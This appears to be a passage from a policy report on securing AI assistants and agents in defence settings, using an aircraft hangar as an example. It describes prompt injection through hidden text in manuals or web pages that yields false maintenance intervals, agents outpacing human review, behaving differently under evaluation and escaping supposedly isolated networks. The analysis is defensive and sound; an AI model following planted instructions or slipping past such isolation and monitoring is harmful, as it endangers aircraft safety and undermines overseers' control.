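| Give a false inspection interval | None | Intervals from an approved database, shown beside the original page |
| Close a work order before anyone has done the work | None | A mechanic's approval for every closure |

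Isolating a hangar's network makes theft harder because an attacker must get stolen records out of the hangar to use them. It gives less protection against a false maintenance interval, which causes harm without any data leaving the hangar. Isolation can even prolong that harm, because a warning from the supplier may not arrive until the next drive is brought in.

Hangar staff could also compare the text that software extracts from each manual with the text visible on the page. This would expose white text but not a visible instruction, which could go unnoticed in a rarely read appendix. Filters that search for suspicious instructions may help, but the Australian Signals Directorate describes such input controls as only a partial remedy.

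Connected assistants draw on more sources that an attacker could tamper with. Gemini on GenAI.mil checks its answers against stored Google search results, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, so an attacker might try hiding instructions on a public web page. In June, the CDAO also began moving the data behind its policy search tool into GenAI.mil (CDAO, 2026). Official policies are much safer than web pages, but the department still has to control who can add or edit them.

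### Guidance on agents

The May guidance on agents recommends that developers give each agent its own cryptographic identity and only the permissions it needs. Software should check permissions at every action, not just when the agent starts. Agents should use only approved tools, stop and ask a person when uncertain, and be unable to change their own permissions or logs. Operators should be able to return to an earlier version. Under these measures, the assistant in the hangar could read manuals and draft work orders but not close them.

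These limits are sensible because they reduce the damage from a prompt injection even when nobody detects it. They help less with false answers, since an assistant with no tools can still give a mechanic the wrong interval.

The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The US National Security Agency, part of the Department of Defense, co-wrote this advice, which is not binding. The department's plans to use agents in battle management and attacks go beyond it.

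The department's reason, given in the January strategy, is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is a fair argument for using agents to defend a network, because attackers will use them too and human defenders may be too slow. If an agent wrongly blocks a connection, a person can restore it a few minutes later. The argument is much weaker for using agents to choose targets, because nobody can reverse a strike.

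Human review may not keep up with the agents. Army Cyber Command's agents and human staff check in daily, but an agent could take thousands of actions between two checks. The May guidance warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that long logs make it hard to find what matters. Reviewers would do better to approve or reject a few consequential actions before agents take them, such as deleting logs or disconnecting a base, than to skim a complete record the next morning.

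In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was still encouraging organisations to adopt AI for cyber defence, while warning of prompt injection and failures that spread between connected systems.

### What counts as evidence of isolation

Incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 showed that test environments they had believed to be isolated were not.

An authorising official should therefore have any claim of isolation tested. A network diagram or a contractor's statement shows only what the designers intended or the contractor believes, so it would not reveal a forgotten connection or a service with more access than anyone realised.

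Better evidence would come from independent testers who start inside the network, with the same permissions and tools as the agent, and try to reach something outside. The authorisation package should include the date of the test, what the testers tried and how long they had. It should also list every temporary connection, including maintenance laptops, removable drives and update servers. Sensors outside the boundary could then monitor for traffic that should not exist and record it in logs that the agent cannot change.

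Watching an agent for a week without seeing it try to leave would be weaker evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and the agent might also have had no reason to try that week.

An isolation test can go out of date even if the network has not changed. If the hangar replaces its language model with a more capable one, the new model might find a route that the old one missed, or use a tool in a way that the testers had not considered. A new model typically needs no new authorisation, but the official should make a new isolation test a condition of replacing an agent's model. In case the test misses something, the programme should also keep passwords and sensitive files out of the agent's reach unless it needs them.
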